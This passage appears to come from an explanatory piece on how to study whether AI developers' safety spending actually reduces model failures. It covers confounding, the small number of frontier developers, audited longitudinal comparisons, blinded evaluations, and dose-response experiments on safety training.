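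Even with perfect figures, two problems would remain. Developers may spend more on safety because their models are more dangerous, just as cities with more fires employ more firefighters. There are also very few frontier developers. With nine companies, a correlation between spending and safety would have to be above about 0.67 or below about −0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with three it would have to be almost perfect.

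A useful study would therefore follow several developers for a few years. Auditors would record each company's safety work in the same categories. Outside evaluators would give every new model the same unpublished tests and search equal-sized random samples of real use for incidents. The evaluators would have to compare models of similar capability, because more capable models score better on many safety tests. The study could then compare a company's failure rates before and after it changed its safety investment, using companies that hadn't changed theirs as a control group.

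Experiments inside a company would give stronger evidence of cause and effect. A developer could make several copies of a partly trained model, give each copy a different amount of safety training, and let outsiders test them without knowing which was which. If four times as much training halved the failure rate but eight times as much reduced it no further, the developer would know where to stop spending. The developer would also have to record which powers it later gave each model, and how closely people supervised the model, to measure risk compensation.
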